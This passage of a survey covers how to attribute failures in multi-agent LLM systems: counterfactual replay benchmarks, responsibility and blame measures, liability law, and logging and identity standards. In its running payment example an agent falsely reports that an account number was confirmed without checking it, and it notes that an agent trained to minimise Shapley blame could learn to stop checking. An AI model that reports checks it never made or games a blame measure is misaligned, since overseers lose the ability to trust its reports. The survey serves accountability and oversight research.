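All of these scores measure agreement with annotators who had read the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript is not enough to tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The field defines causes by what would have happened otherwise, but mostly asks a model to estimate this. *CoLFA* (2026), for example, instructs the model to assess how correcting an action would have affected the outcome, without running anything.

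One remedy is to create failures whose cause is known in advance. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 such failures. Its makers took successful runs, inserted an error at one step and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives much firmer evidence about the cause than an annotator's opinion, but an artificial error can leave traces that a natural one would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, based on a text game, the agent's written reasoning stops at the inserted error. A rule that always picked the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time without analyzing what went wrong.

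*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the fix it proposes works, without using labels. The tests run in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A model reads a failed run, knowing that it failed but not why, and proposes one new action at one step. The simulator restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue alone. The model cannot pass the agent any advice, because the simulator discards free-text explanations.

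The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so each test has a control, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. The simulator returns to the same step, repeats the agent's original action and lets it continue from there. Five runs of each kind give the score:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Suppose the payment system ran in such a simulator and a model proposed that C open the supplier register at step 10. If the payment succeeded in four runs out of five with that change, against one out of five with C's original approval, the score would be 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. The same proposal would be wrong under Who&When if the benchmark's label were R at step 3. ReplayRCA accepts any step at which a single action could still have made the run succeed, and Canale and Soulis say that step need not be the earliest cause.

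Of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7 scored highest on the 62 failures, at 51.3 points. The ranking means little, because no difference between two models was statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The runs averaged 66 steps, yet a single action proposed by Grok 4.7 raised the success rate by about half of the full scale. This result isn't directly comparable with the 14% or 30% above, since many steps may offer a way to repair a run and only one is labelled. Still, it suggests that current models are better at finding an action that would help than the label-based scores indicate.

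The same experiment casts doubt on the shortcut of always naming the last step as the cause of a failure. Forcing a strong model to change only the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. Canale and Soulis also cite work by Naagarajan and Streif, which found that the shortcut was right 67 to 96% of the time on existing test sets, but hardly better than chance for failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm.

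ReplayRCA tests agents that work alone. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method for teams that holds the history fixed up to one agent's decision, samples other messages or actions the agent could have produced, and measures how the result changes. For the payment, C3 could show whether C and B would have gone ahead without R's false confirmation at step 8.

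The most serious difficulty with rerunning is chance. If the new action made no difference, and five of the ten runs succeeded for unrelated reasons, a split at least as favourable as four successes against one would still occur about one time in ten. An average over 62 failures can tolerate this much noise, but a verdict on a single failure would need many more runs.

Canale and Soulis limited the problem by choosing stable failures. They kept a run only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five restarts. This makes the test clean but excludes intermittent failures, which are probably the ones investigators most need help with.

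A rerun also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state. This was possible for the simulated shop because it is a computer program, and the researchers verified that replaying the recorded actions reproduced every observation exactly. Nobody can reset a bank transfer, a changed website or a supplier's email reply in this way, and OpenAI could not fully recreate the environment even for its own model's misbehaviour. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) takes up the separate question of which reconstructed situations are good enough to analyse. For the real payment, the company could at best build a copy of its system with a fake bank, and then argue about how closely the copy resembled the original.

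### Disagreement and joint causes

Even without these practical problems, there may be no single right answer. The annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the annotators agreed before discussing their labels. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then agreed on one label per run through discussion, but this consensus can hide cases where two readings were equally good.

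This makes scores harder to interpret, because a method that disagrees with the label may be wrong or may agree with the annotator who gave way. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe one response, a test set of 289 failures called MP-Bench, in which each failure can have several labelled steps. They also find that researchers have not agreed on what attribution means. Some use the term for identifying the moment when a failure becomes visible, some for identifying the event that triggered it, and some for identifying who should answer for it.

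Correcting any one of the four steps in the table above would have saved the payment, so choosing the earliest as the cause is a convention. The choice is harder when no single correction would have been enough. If R had copied the wrong account number and B had independently entered the wrong amount, correcting either mistake alone would still have left a failed payment.

The correction rule has two readings, which give different results in this case. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that B's mistake is corrected along with R's, so R at step 3 is decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) restates the rule so that the run continues after the correction with no further adjustments. B then still enters the wrong amount,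 so no step is decisive.

Wang and colleagues fill this gap by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their cases, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short computer program. The web-browsing agent returned an incomplete explanation of the programming language at step 8, the orchestrator passed it on unchecked at step 9, and the assistant made up an answer at step 12. The method chose step 12 because it estimated that correcting either earlier step would have helped but not been enough.

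Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides the credit among the steps instead. His method reruns the trajectory with different steps changed and gives each step its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A step's Shapley value is the difference that correcting it makes, averaged over every order in which the steps could be corrected. In the case of the two independent mistakes, whichever correction comes second fixes the payment. The corrections of R and B each come second in half of the orders, so R and B receive ½ each.

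In a test on a synthetic model in which two steps jointly caused the outcome, the method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step a score near zero. This confirms that the arithmetic works when the causes are known, but Shah validated the method only on synthetic models of this kind. The number of possible orders also grows so fast with the number of steps that the method can give only a rough estimate for a long run.

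Other researchers classify failures by kind instead of locating them. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. According to *CatchBench* (2026), it classifies complete traces. Qi and colleagues summarize its three categories as faults in the specification or design of the system, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result or to stop at the right time. The payment run has elements of all three. Nobody had made sure that C would consult the register, R told B something it had not established, and C's check verified nothing. A developer may find these categories more useful than a step number because each calls for a different repair.

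Counts over many runs are also more reliable than verdicts on single runs. On the Magentic-One logs, no method found more than 9% of the decisive steps, but all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors. A company could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but it could not use the same methods to decide who should answer for one lost payment. Wang and colleagues warn that their method is an aid to human analysis and not an automated mechanism for judgement or accountability.

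## Dividing responsibility among agents and the people behind them

The correction rule attributes the 48,000-euro loss to R alone, although B or C could also have prevented it. To judge how much each agent contributed, the company needs a measure that can assign a value to more than one agent. To recover the money, it also needs to know which people or firms are behind the agents.

### Degrees of responsibility

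The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes passes this test. If she wins by 11 to 0, none of the eleven votes does, because any one voter could have switched sides without changing the result. Yet it would be odd to conclude that none of the votes contributed to her win.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), get round this by letting the investigator change some of the other votes first. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before this voter's choice makes the difference. The voter's degree of responsibility is then

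1 / (1 + k)

A voter's degree of responsibility for an election result is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must switch before that voter's vote decides the election. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, k is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other votes must switch first, so each voter has degree 1/6. An act that is not a cause under any such change has degree 0.

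In the payment run, R, B and C all have degree 1, since correcting any one of them would have been enough. If instead R copies a wrong account number and B independently enters a wrong amount, k is 1 for both agents and each has degree 1/2.

This is a strange way to judge conduct, because B's typing error is no less careless when R has also made a mistake. The measure makes more sense as a test of how much a system depends on one part, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check fault tolerance. If two independent checks each suffice to catch a wrong account number, each has degree of responsibility 1/2 for catching it, and the company can lose one check and still catch the error.

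The measure tracks human judgement to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado based on a triangle-counting game. A version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how participants assigned responsibility within groups better than did the simple test for a cause or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right number.

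A more serious weakness is that the degree depends on how the investigator models the events. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model records only who threw, Suzy has degree 1/2. If it also records whose stone hit the bottle, she can have degree 1. Two auditors could therefore agree on every event in the payment run and still disagree on the degrees, because one modelled the run in more detail.

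### What an agent could have known

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate quantity, "blame", that does. Blame is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by the probability of each situation.

Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. Nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10.

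B's position was similar. Suppose R's confirmation and C's approval gave B reason to think there was only a 2% chance that the number was wrong. B's blame for the loss would then be 0.02, although its degree of responsibility is 1. C's blame would be just as low if the company considered only what C had read. But C could have opened the supplier register and learned that the number was outdated, so its blame is close to 1 when measured by what it should have known.

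Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know of the side effect, his blame is 0, but a lawyer may argue that he should have known and checked the patient's blood pressure. Which standard applies cannot be calculated. The payment company has to set the standard beforehand, for instance by requiring C to open the register before every approval.

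Chockler and Halpern leave intention out of both quantities by design. R would have the same degree of responsibility whether it made an honest mistake or lied at step 8.

### Shares that add up

The three degrees in the payment run add up to 3, so they cannot divide a bill the way Shapley shares can, which always add up to the whole. Shah's method of averaging over every order of correction works for agents as well as for steps. For two agents, the two measures compare as follows.

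| How the two errors combine | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| The failure needs both | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Either is enough for the failure | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The company can use the degrees, but not the shares, to determine whether one agent alone could have prevented the loss, because the shares are the same in both rows.

In the payment run, whichever agent comes first saves the payment. Each of the three agents comes first in a third of the orders, so each is assigned a third of the loss, or 16,000 euros. The company could also divide the loss among the four faulty steps, at 12,000 euros each. R took two of those steps, so its share would be 24,000 euros. The formula is equally valid for both divisions, but R's developer would prefer to count agents and the other developers would prefer to count steps.

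Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend Shapley shares with three requirements. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, renaming the agents must change nothing, and an agent that adds more to the blame of every possible group must not receive less. Young proved in 1985 that only Shapley shares meet all three.

Friedenberg and Halpern's own contribution is a way to measure the group's blame before dividing it. In their main example, 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so each can say that his own catch makes almost no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore base the group's blame on how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate. The group has little blame if no two of them speak the same language, but a great deal if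 they could easily have agreed on fines. The Shapley formula then divides the blame among them.

Not everyone accepts that a group's blame can be fully divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination and cannot be credited to any one ingredient. Someone who holds this view would reject the requirement that individual shares of blame add up to the group's total.

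### Why good blame rules conflict

A company may also want to assign blame for how a team usually performs. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study this with a multi-agent Markov decision process. In each state, all the agents choose an action. Their joint choice determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and J(π) is the total reward to expect from the joint policy π, with later rewards counting for less. If π* is the best possible joint policy, the amount of blame to distribute is the shortfall

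Δ = J(π*) − J(π)

They set out several properties that a blame rule should have. Four of them are:

- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the shortfall receive equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that makes no difference to any group's shortfall receives none.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never receives more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team at least as well, given what the others do.

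Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can have all four properties. Shapley shares have the first three but lack performance monotonicity, and its absence can have perverse results. Suppose the payment team earns the following amounts, in thousands of euros a month.

| | C does not check | C checks every payment |
|---|---|---|
| R is careless | 3 | 4 |
| R is careful | 10 | 6 |

Checking slows payments, so it is worthwhile only if R is careless. R is careless here, so when C checks, the shortfall from the best possible result of 10 drops from 7 to 6. Yet C's Shapley share of the blame rises from 0.5 to 2, because the share also depends on how C would perform alongside a careful R, in which case checking would lower the team's result by 4. If the company trained C to minimise its Shapley blame, C would learn to stop checking.

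Two other rules avoid this, at a price.

| Rule | Blame for R and C without checks (shortfall 7) | Blame for R and C with checks (shortfall 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares | 6.5 and 0.5 | 4 and 2 |
| Marginal contribution | 7 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Average participation | 3.5 and 1.5 | 1.7 and 1 |

Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame according to how much it could have improved the result by changing alone. In this example, it assigns a total blame of 8 for a shortfall of 7, and then only 2 for a shortfall of 6. It does worse when agents have to change together. In one simulation, four agents all made the wrong choice, and at least two had to change to improve the result. The method assigned no blame to any of them because none could have improved the result alone.

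Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. For every possible group of agents, it takes what the group could have gained by acting differently, divides this equally among the members that matter to the outcome, and averages over the groups. It never distributes more than the shortfall, but it leaves part of the shortfall unassigned. It guarantees performance monotonicity only while the set of agents that matter stays the same.

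They also require that an agent not receive more blame merely because the investigator is unsure how it behaves. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The investigator satisfies it by giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence. This is fair when someone other than the agent's owner keeps its records, but an owner who keeps them benefits from any gaps.

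### Causes in a single run

An auditor who asks about one payment on one day needs a different analysis. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) provides one for agents that each see only part of the situation. It adds a causal model that holds the run's chance events fixed, so the auditor can change an action and calculate what would have followed.

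It is hard to judge whether one agent's choice caused a harm, because other agents would have reacted to a different choice. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. An influential definition by Halpern and Pearl counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have survived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for such reactions, and under it the bodyguard's choice is not a cause.

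Reactions can also lower an agent's degree of responsibility when they should not. Suppose an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity and would have tried again at the second had the water still been clean. Saving the victim takes two changes instead of one, so the assassin's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition falls from 1 to 1/2. The more determined assassin therefore appears less responsible. A payment agent that would have retried a blocked transfer would also appear less responsible than one that would have given up. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by not counting the agent's own further misdeeds in its favour.

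In tests of the definitions on a card game where two agents play against two opponents, correcting the older definitions' errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112% in total, depending on the method. Even a simple five-round game had 19 sets of minimal changes that would have turned a draw into a win.

The method is still far from use on language models. The investigator must know every agent's policy and the chance events of the run, and the method searches through all the alternative actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) reduces the computation needed for the search by using Monte Carlo tree search. This does not help an auditor who has only the trace and does not know how B would have reacted to a different message.

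### Many hands and responsibility gaps

R, B and C cannot repay anything, even if someone accurately calculates their shares of responsibility. The people behind the agents include the developers of the underlying models, whoever configured C to read R's note instead of the register, and the head of finance who approved the system.

This is the problem of many hands, which Bovens discussed and the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson argued that making the person at the top answer for everything distorts the idea of responsibility, as does spreading responsibility over the whole group. Like Bovens, he preferred to judge individuals, asking whether each person's conduct helped cause the result and was voluntary. For the payment company, much of the evidence for these judgments is outside the trace, in design documents, test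 results and approvals.

Computers add further difficulties. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in 1996. They are many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and ownership without liability, where a software firm keeps its rights in a product but disclaims responsibility through its terms of service. All four could arise over the 48,000 euros. For example, R's developer might say that language models sometimes make false statements and that its contract excludes losses.

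In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers and operators cannot fully predict or control what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, but the machine itself is not an appropriate target for blame. Daniel Tigard disagreed in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that existing ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases.

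The payment run supports the sceptics. Nobody could have predicted the exact message R sent at step 8, but language models are known to sometimes report checks they have not made. Giving C access to the register and requiring it to look was an ordinary precaution. A gap is more plausible where an agent does something its developer had no reason to guard against, and there are fewer such actions as more incidents are published.

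### Liability along a chain of delegation

Courts have to assign the loss even when the moral question is hard. Anita Srinivasan, a law student, argues in a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog that current rules assume one agent with an identifiable developer and user. Suppose instead that the payment company uses a coordinating agent from one firm, which selects R, B and C from three other firms while it works, so that no person chose the combination.

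Srinivasan considers three legal doctrines. The component parts doctrine governs products assembled from other firms' parts, but it assumes that the parts were fixed in advance. A court would have to decide whether the coordinator's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never chose. Under *respondeat superior*, a principal such as an employer is liable for those who act on its behalf, but she argues that this applies only if someone authorised the specific actions. Rules on joint wrongdoers fit better, but the injured party must show what each wrongdoer contributed, and most systems do not record what passed between the agents.

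California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. As Srinivasan describes it, the law bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not determine which of four firms should pay. She suggests three possible rules.

| Rule | Effect on the 48,000 euros |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The company can collect the full amount from any liable firm, which must then seek contributions from the others. |
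| Proportional fault | Each firm pays only its own share, so the company loses the share of any firm that cannot pay. |
| Presumption against the coordinator's developer | The coordinator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can rebut the presumption. |

Proportional fault resembles Shapley shares. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied these shares to cases where the damage each party does depends on what earlier parties did, and found that the results fit some existing case law. Joint and several liability looks more like giving every agent a degree of 1. However, Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that the law treats each party as fully to blame, and think that legal penalties also reflect other considerations.

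Srinivasan's post cites no court decision on agents, so its account of how well the doctrines would work is a prediction. But it is hard to dispute her practical point that only proportional fault requires a detailed account of what every agent did, which is the evidence a chain of separately owned agents is least likely to preserve.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

People can decide beforehand who will answer for an agent's actions, instead of apportioning fault afterwards. In a 2015 paper on military robots, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficient standing could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, even if that person did not cause them. A company can do the same by making the head of finance answerable for every payment.

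Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give a formal reason for such an arrangement. They hold an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. In their example, launching American Minuteman missiles requires an order from the president and two officers turning their keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have prevented it. But if the country is under attack and the missiles do not launch, nobody is responsible, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

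The payment team has the same weakness. If C wrongly rejects a valid invoice, C is not responsible for the missing payment in this sense, because B might have refused to pay even if C had approved the invoice. Naumov and Tao prove that such gaps disappear only if every possible course of events includes a point where one agent can decide the outcome either way. They call this an elected dictatorship, because different agents can hold that power in different circumstances. A dean who can either decide a question or pass it to a committee remains responsible whatever the committee decides. Similarly, a head of finance who could approve or block any payment would remain responsible for the routine ones left to the agents.

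Companies require two approvals so that no one person can send money to the wrong place, and a head of finance who can force a payment through removes that protection. But *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that two decision-makers can keep it clear who is accountable only if one of them decides alone.

An agent needs knowledge as well as power to be responsible for an outcome. If Bob draws the short straw, he could have drawn the long one, but nobody would hold him responsible, because he could not tell which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore require that, where information is incomplete, the agent also know how to prevent the outcome. A head of finance who approves hundreds of payments a day without seeing the register has the authority to stop a bad payment but, much like Bob, cannot tell which one it is.

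Thompson also rejected making one person answer for everything, and doing so may change that person's behaviour for the worse. Cranefield and Oren cite March and Olsen's finding that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. The developers of R and C also have less reason to improve their agents if someone else is always held responsible.

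How far anyone can assign roles depends on who controls the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. A single organisation that governs all the agents can appoint someone. Several organisations that share a platform have to agree on the roles in the platform's rules. On the open internet, no central authority can assign roles, and some failures are beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls.

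The two approaches can work together within one company, or under a contract between several, because accountability involves more than one remedy. Cranefield and Oren summarise a list by Gibbons that includes correcting the error, compensating for the harm, penalising those responsible and preventing the error from happening again. The payment company can make the head of finance responsible for paying the supplier at once, whoever was at fault. It can then use the trace to decide which agent to repair and how much to claim from each developer.

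## What to record when several agents work together

The payment company can use the trace to claim money from R's developer only if the trace contains the evidence the claim needs. Someone has to decide before the run what to record, because much of the evidence disappears afterwards. Even if each agent keeps a good log of its own work, that log may leave out how the agent affected the others.

### The fields of the record

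| Field | What to record | What it would show in the payment run |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and context | All the text the model received before the step, including its standing instructions | C had the draft payment and R's note, but nothing from the supplier register |
| Model and software | The model version that answered, its settings, and the version of the surrounding software | Whether C ran in the form the company had tested |
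| Tool calls | Each request, with its result or error | R made no check between steps 3 and 8 |
| Memory | What the agent read or wrote, and who wrote it first | Whether the old number came from an earlier run |
| Messages | Sender, recipient, content, an identifier, and the message it answers | R told B that the number was confirmed |
| Approvals | Who approved what, under which rule, and what they had seen | C approved the payment after seeing only R's note |
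| Environment | The relevant outside facts before and after the step | The number in the register at step 10, and the bank's receipt |

Inputs need their own field because an agent's software may shorten or drop older text before it calls the model, so the conversation in the log can differ from what the model received. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the full traces that made the decisive step easier to find included these inputs.

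A company may request a model by a general name and get whichever version the provider currently serves under it, so the record should include both the name and the version. The model is only one part of the agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish it from the harness, which runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, and the scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. If someone changed C's harness last week so that C no longer receives the register, the change won't show up in the model version.

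Vineis and colleagues sort the observations in a trace into user queries, tool inputs, tool outputs, reflections, errors and final responses. R's message to B doesn't fit any of these types well. Like a tool output, it comes from outside B, but it is another model's claim and may be false. A record of several agents therefore needs a separate type for messages between agents.

It is less obvious whether to keep the agents' written reasoning, since the text may not match what the model computed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved system states are not, in general, enough to faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning later. That is a good reason to keep the text, provided that readers treat it as something the agent wrote and not as proof of why it acted.

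### Joining separate logs

Suppose R, B and C each keep a complete, timestamped log. If C's clock runs three minutes slow, an auditor who sorts the entries by time may wrongly conclude that C's approval came before R's confirmation.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport dealt with this problem in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He defined an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, if at least one of these conditions holds:

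- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt.
- There is an event c such that a → c and c → b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

Lamport also showed how to number events consistently with this order. Each agent keeps a counter, raises it by one at every step, and attaches it to its messages. An agent that receives a message sets its counter to the larger of its own value and the message's, plus one. If a → b, then a has the lower number. The reverse does not hold, because concurrent events can also have different numbers.

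To apply the definition, an investigator must match each message's receipt with its sending, so every message needs an identifier that appears in both agents' logs. It also helps to record a shared run identifier, which shows which entries belong to the same payment, and a parent identifier, which shows which step started the current one.

Developers do not always record these links in a usable form. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents help engineers monitor software. Each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request from one agent to another has to join the logs afterwards. The AI modules of Drupal, a system for managing websites, record the identifiers, but in a form that is hard to use. According to the change request *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, software can find the run and the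 agent that started it only by searching for prefixes in a free-form list of tags.

### The message graph of the payment run

The table below shows all twelve steps, with the missing ones filled in. The fourth column gives the step in another agent's log that each step responds to, and the last column gives Lamport's counter.

| Step | Agent | Action | Responds to | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
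| 1 | R | Opens the supplier's mail | | 1 |
| 2 | R | Writes the amount in a note | | 2 |
| 3 | R | Copies the outdated account number into the note | | 3 |
| 4 | R | Sends B the note | | 4 |
| 5 | B | Drafts the payment from the note | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | B | Asks R whether the number is right | | 6 |
| 7 | B | Saves the draft | | 7 |
| 8 | R | Tells B that the number is confirmed | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | B | Sends C the draft and R's note | 8 | 8 |
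| 10 | C | Compares them and approves | 9 | 9 |
| 11 | B | Pays | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | B | Files the bank's receipt | | 11 |

In a message graph, each step is a point with arrows to the same agent's next step and to any step another agent takes in response. Steps 7 and 8 are concurrent because B saved the draft without waiting for R's answer.

Each agent's log looks reasonable by itself. R received a question and answered it. B got confirmation from one agent and approval from another before it paid. C compared a draft with a note and found the same account number in both.

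The graph shows that B's two assurances had a single source. The number in the draft traces back from step 10 through steps 9, 5 and 4 to step 3, and the number in the note traces back through steps 9 and 4 to the same step. C was comparing R's number with a copy of that number. No arrow leads from the supplier register to any of the three agents, so nobody had checked the number against a source that R hadn't written.

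An investigator needs the contents of the messages as well as their order to see this. Lamport's relation establishes that step 3 could have affected step 10, but not that the account number came from step 3. W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary from 2013 for describing where data comes from, distinguishes things, activities and agents, and can record that one thing "was derived from" another (*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, 2026). The company could use it to record that the draft was derived from R's note. It would still need a rerun to establish whether C would have rejected a different number, because the graph would not show that.

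A graph built only from messages can also miss information passed through other channels, such as shared files. If R had saved its note in a shared folder and C had opened it there, C would have received the number without any message from R or B. The record therefore has to include writing and reading a shared file in the same way as sending and receiving a message, along with the version of the file that C read.

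### What current standards carry

Firms cannot combine their logs if each uses its own format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats for reporting what software does. Its basic unit is the span, one timed operation with an identifier and usually a parent span. Its conventions for generative AI define a span for each agent invocation, model call and tool call. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), these conventions include fields for the model requested, the model that responded and the number of tokens used, and now cover workflows.

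These conventions are not finished. In a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August. *The Two-Ledger Model*, from November, still lists their status as "Development". Field names also change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing software should not switch to newer names by default. This protects users from sudden changes, but it also means that two agents' logs can record the same fact under different names.

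A tree of spans also leaves out part of the message graph. B called R at step 6 and C at step 9, so the tree shows both calls as branches of B's run, but it doesn't show that C's check relied on R's note. OpenTelemetry allows additional links between spans, but a developer has to add them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* says such formats do not fully capture messages between agents, memory items, retrieved passages or changes in the outside world. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* adds that the standards specify what to capture, but not whether that is enough to reconstruct a decision.

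The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) governs messages between agents, including agents of different firms. In version 1.0, each message has an identifier and can refer to a task and a wider conversation. But the message labels its sender only as "user" (the side that made the request) or "agent" (the side that answers it). The sender's identity has to come from the login to the connection, which another system may record. The system with five separate logs uses A2A, and its developers write that passing trace identifiers with the messages would make a request easy to follow.

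The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its version of 28 July 2026 sets the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. A trace can now follow a tool call from the agent's software to the server and on to whatever the server calls, and appear as one tree, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project is phasing out MCP's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records instead, so MCP users will depend on the unfinished conventions.

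The July version also removed sessions, which had grouped related calls. A server that needs to connect several calls now issues an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This helps investigators because the identifier appears in the record of tool calls.

Approvals have become slightly harder to follow. When a tool needs a person's confirmation, the server returns a request for input and the agent's software repeats the original call with the answer attached, so a log will contain two calls for one action. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a server that has to match a question with its answer across these retries must add its own identifier.

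### Identifying an agent and its principal

The letters R, B and C are enough to identify the agents in an example, but a company that runs forty copies of B also needs to tell the copies apart. Under MCP, an agent's software should give its name and version with each request, but it doesn't have to. All forty copies could give the same name and version.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Anyone dealing with an agent can use its identifier to recognise that it is an agent, and which one. Identifiers must distinguish individual instances to be useful in an inquiry, because two copies of B with the same model and instructions will have received different messages. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds identity binding, which links an agent to a person or organisation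 that can answer for what it does.

Anyone can copy a plain identifier, so the link to a principal needs a signature. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the login standards that websites already use. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the agent may do. In the payment run, the head of finance could issue a token allowing one instance of B to make payments of up to 10,000 euros. The bank could check the signature and the limit before paying, and the log would connect the payment to the person who authorised B.

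B might pass part of its task to another agent, which would then need a credential derived from B's. *The Two-Ledger Model* describes a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Under this proposal, each delegation adds a signature to the chain. The token can include a spending limit but, by design, keeps no running balance. If B split an invoice into five payments of 9,600 euros, some other system would have to add them up.

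Credentials of this kind would not have prevented the loss of the 48,000 euros, because they can show that B was entitled to pay but not that R had checked the account number. There is also no settled standard for them yet. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues listed agent identity standards among the gaps for researchers and standards bodies to fill. The same month, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) made agent identity and messaging between agents priorities for future versions of MCP.

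### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Raza and colleagues want each decision to come with a standard summary of its evidence, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains:

- a short plan, including the options the agent rejected
- references to the sources it used
- its tool calls, with results and errors
- any safety rules it triggered and any differences in how it treats groups of people
- signatures and times
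- estimates of the energy and computing used, where someone can measure them.

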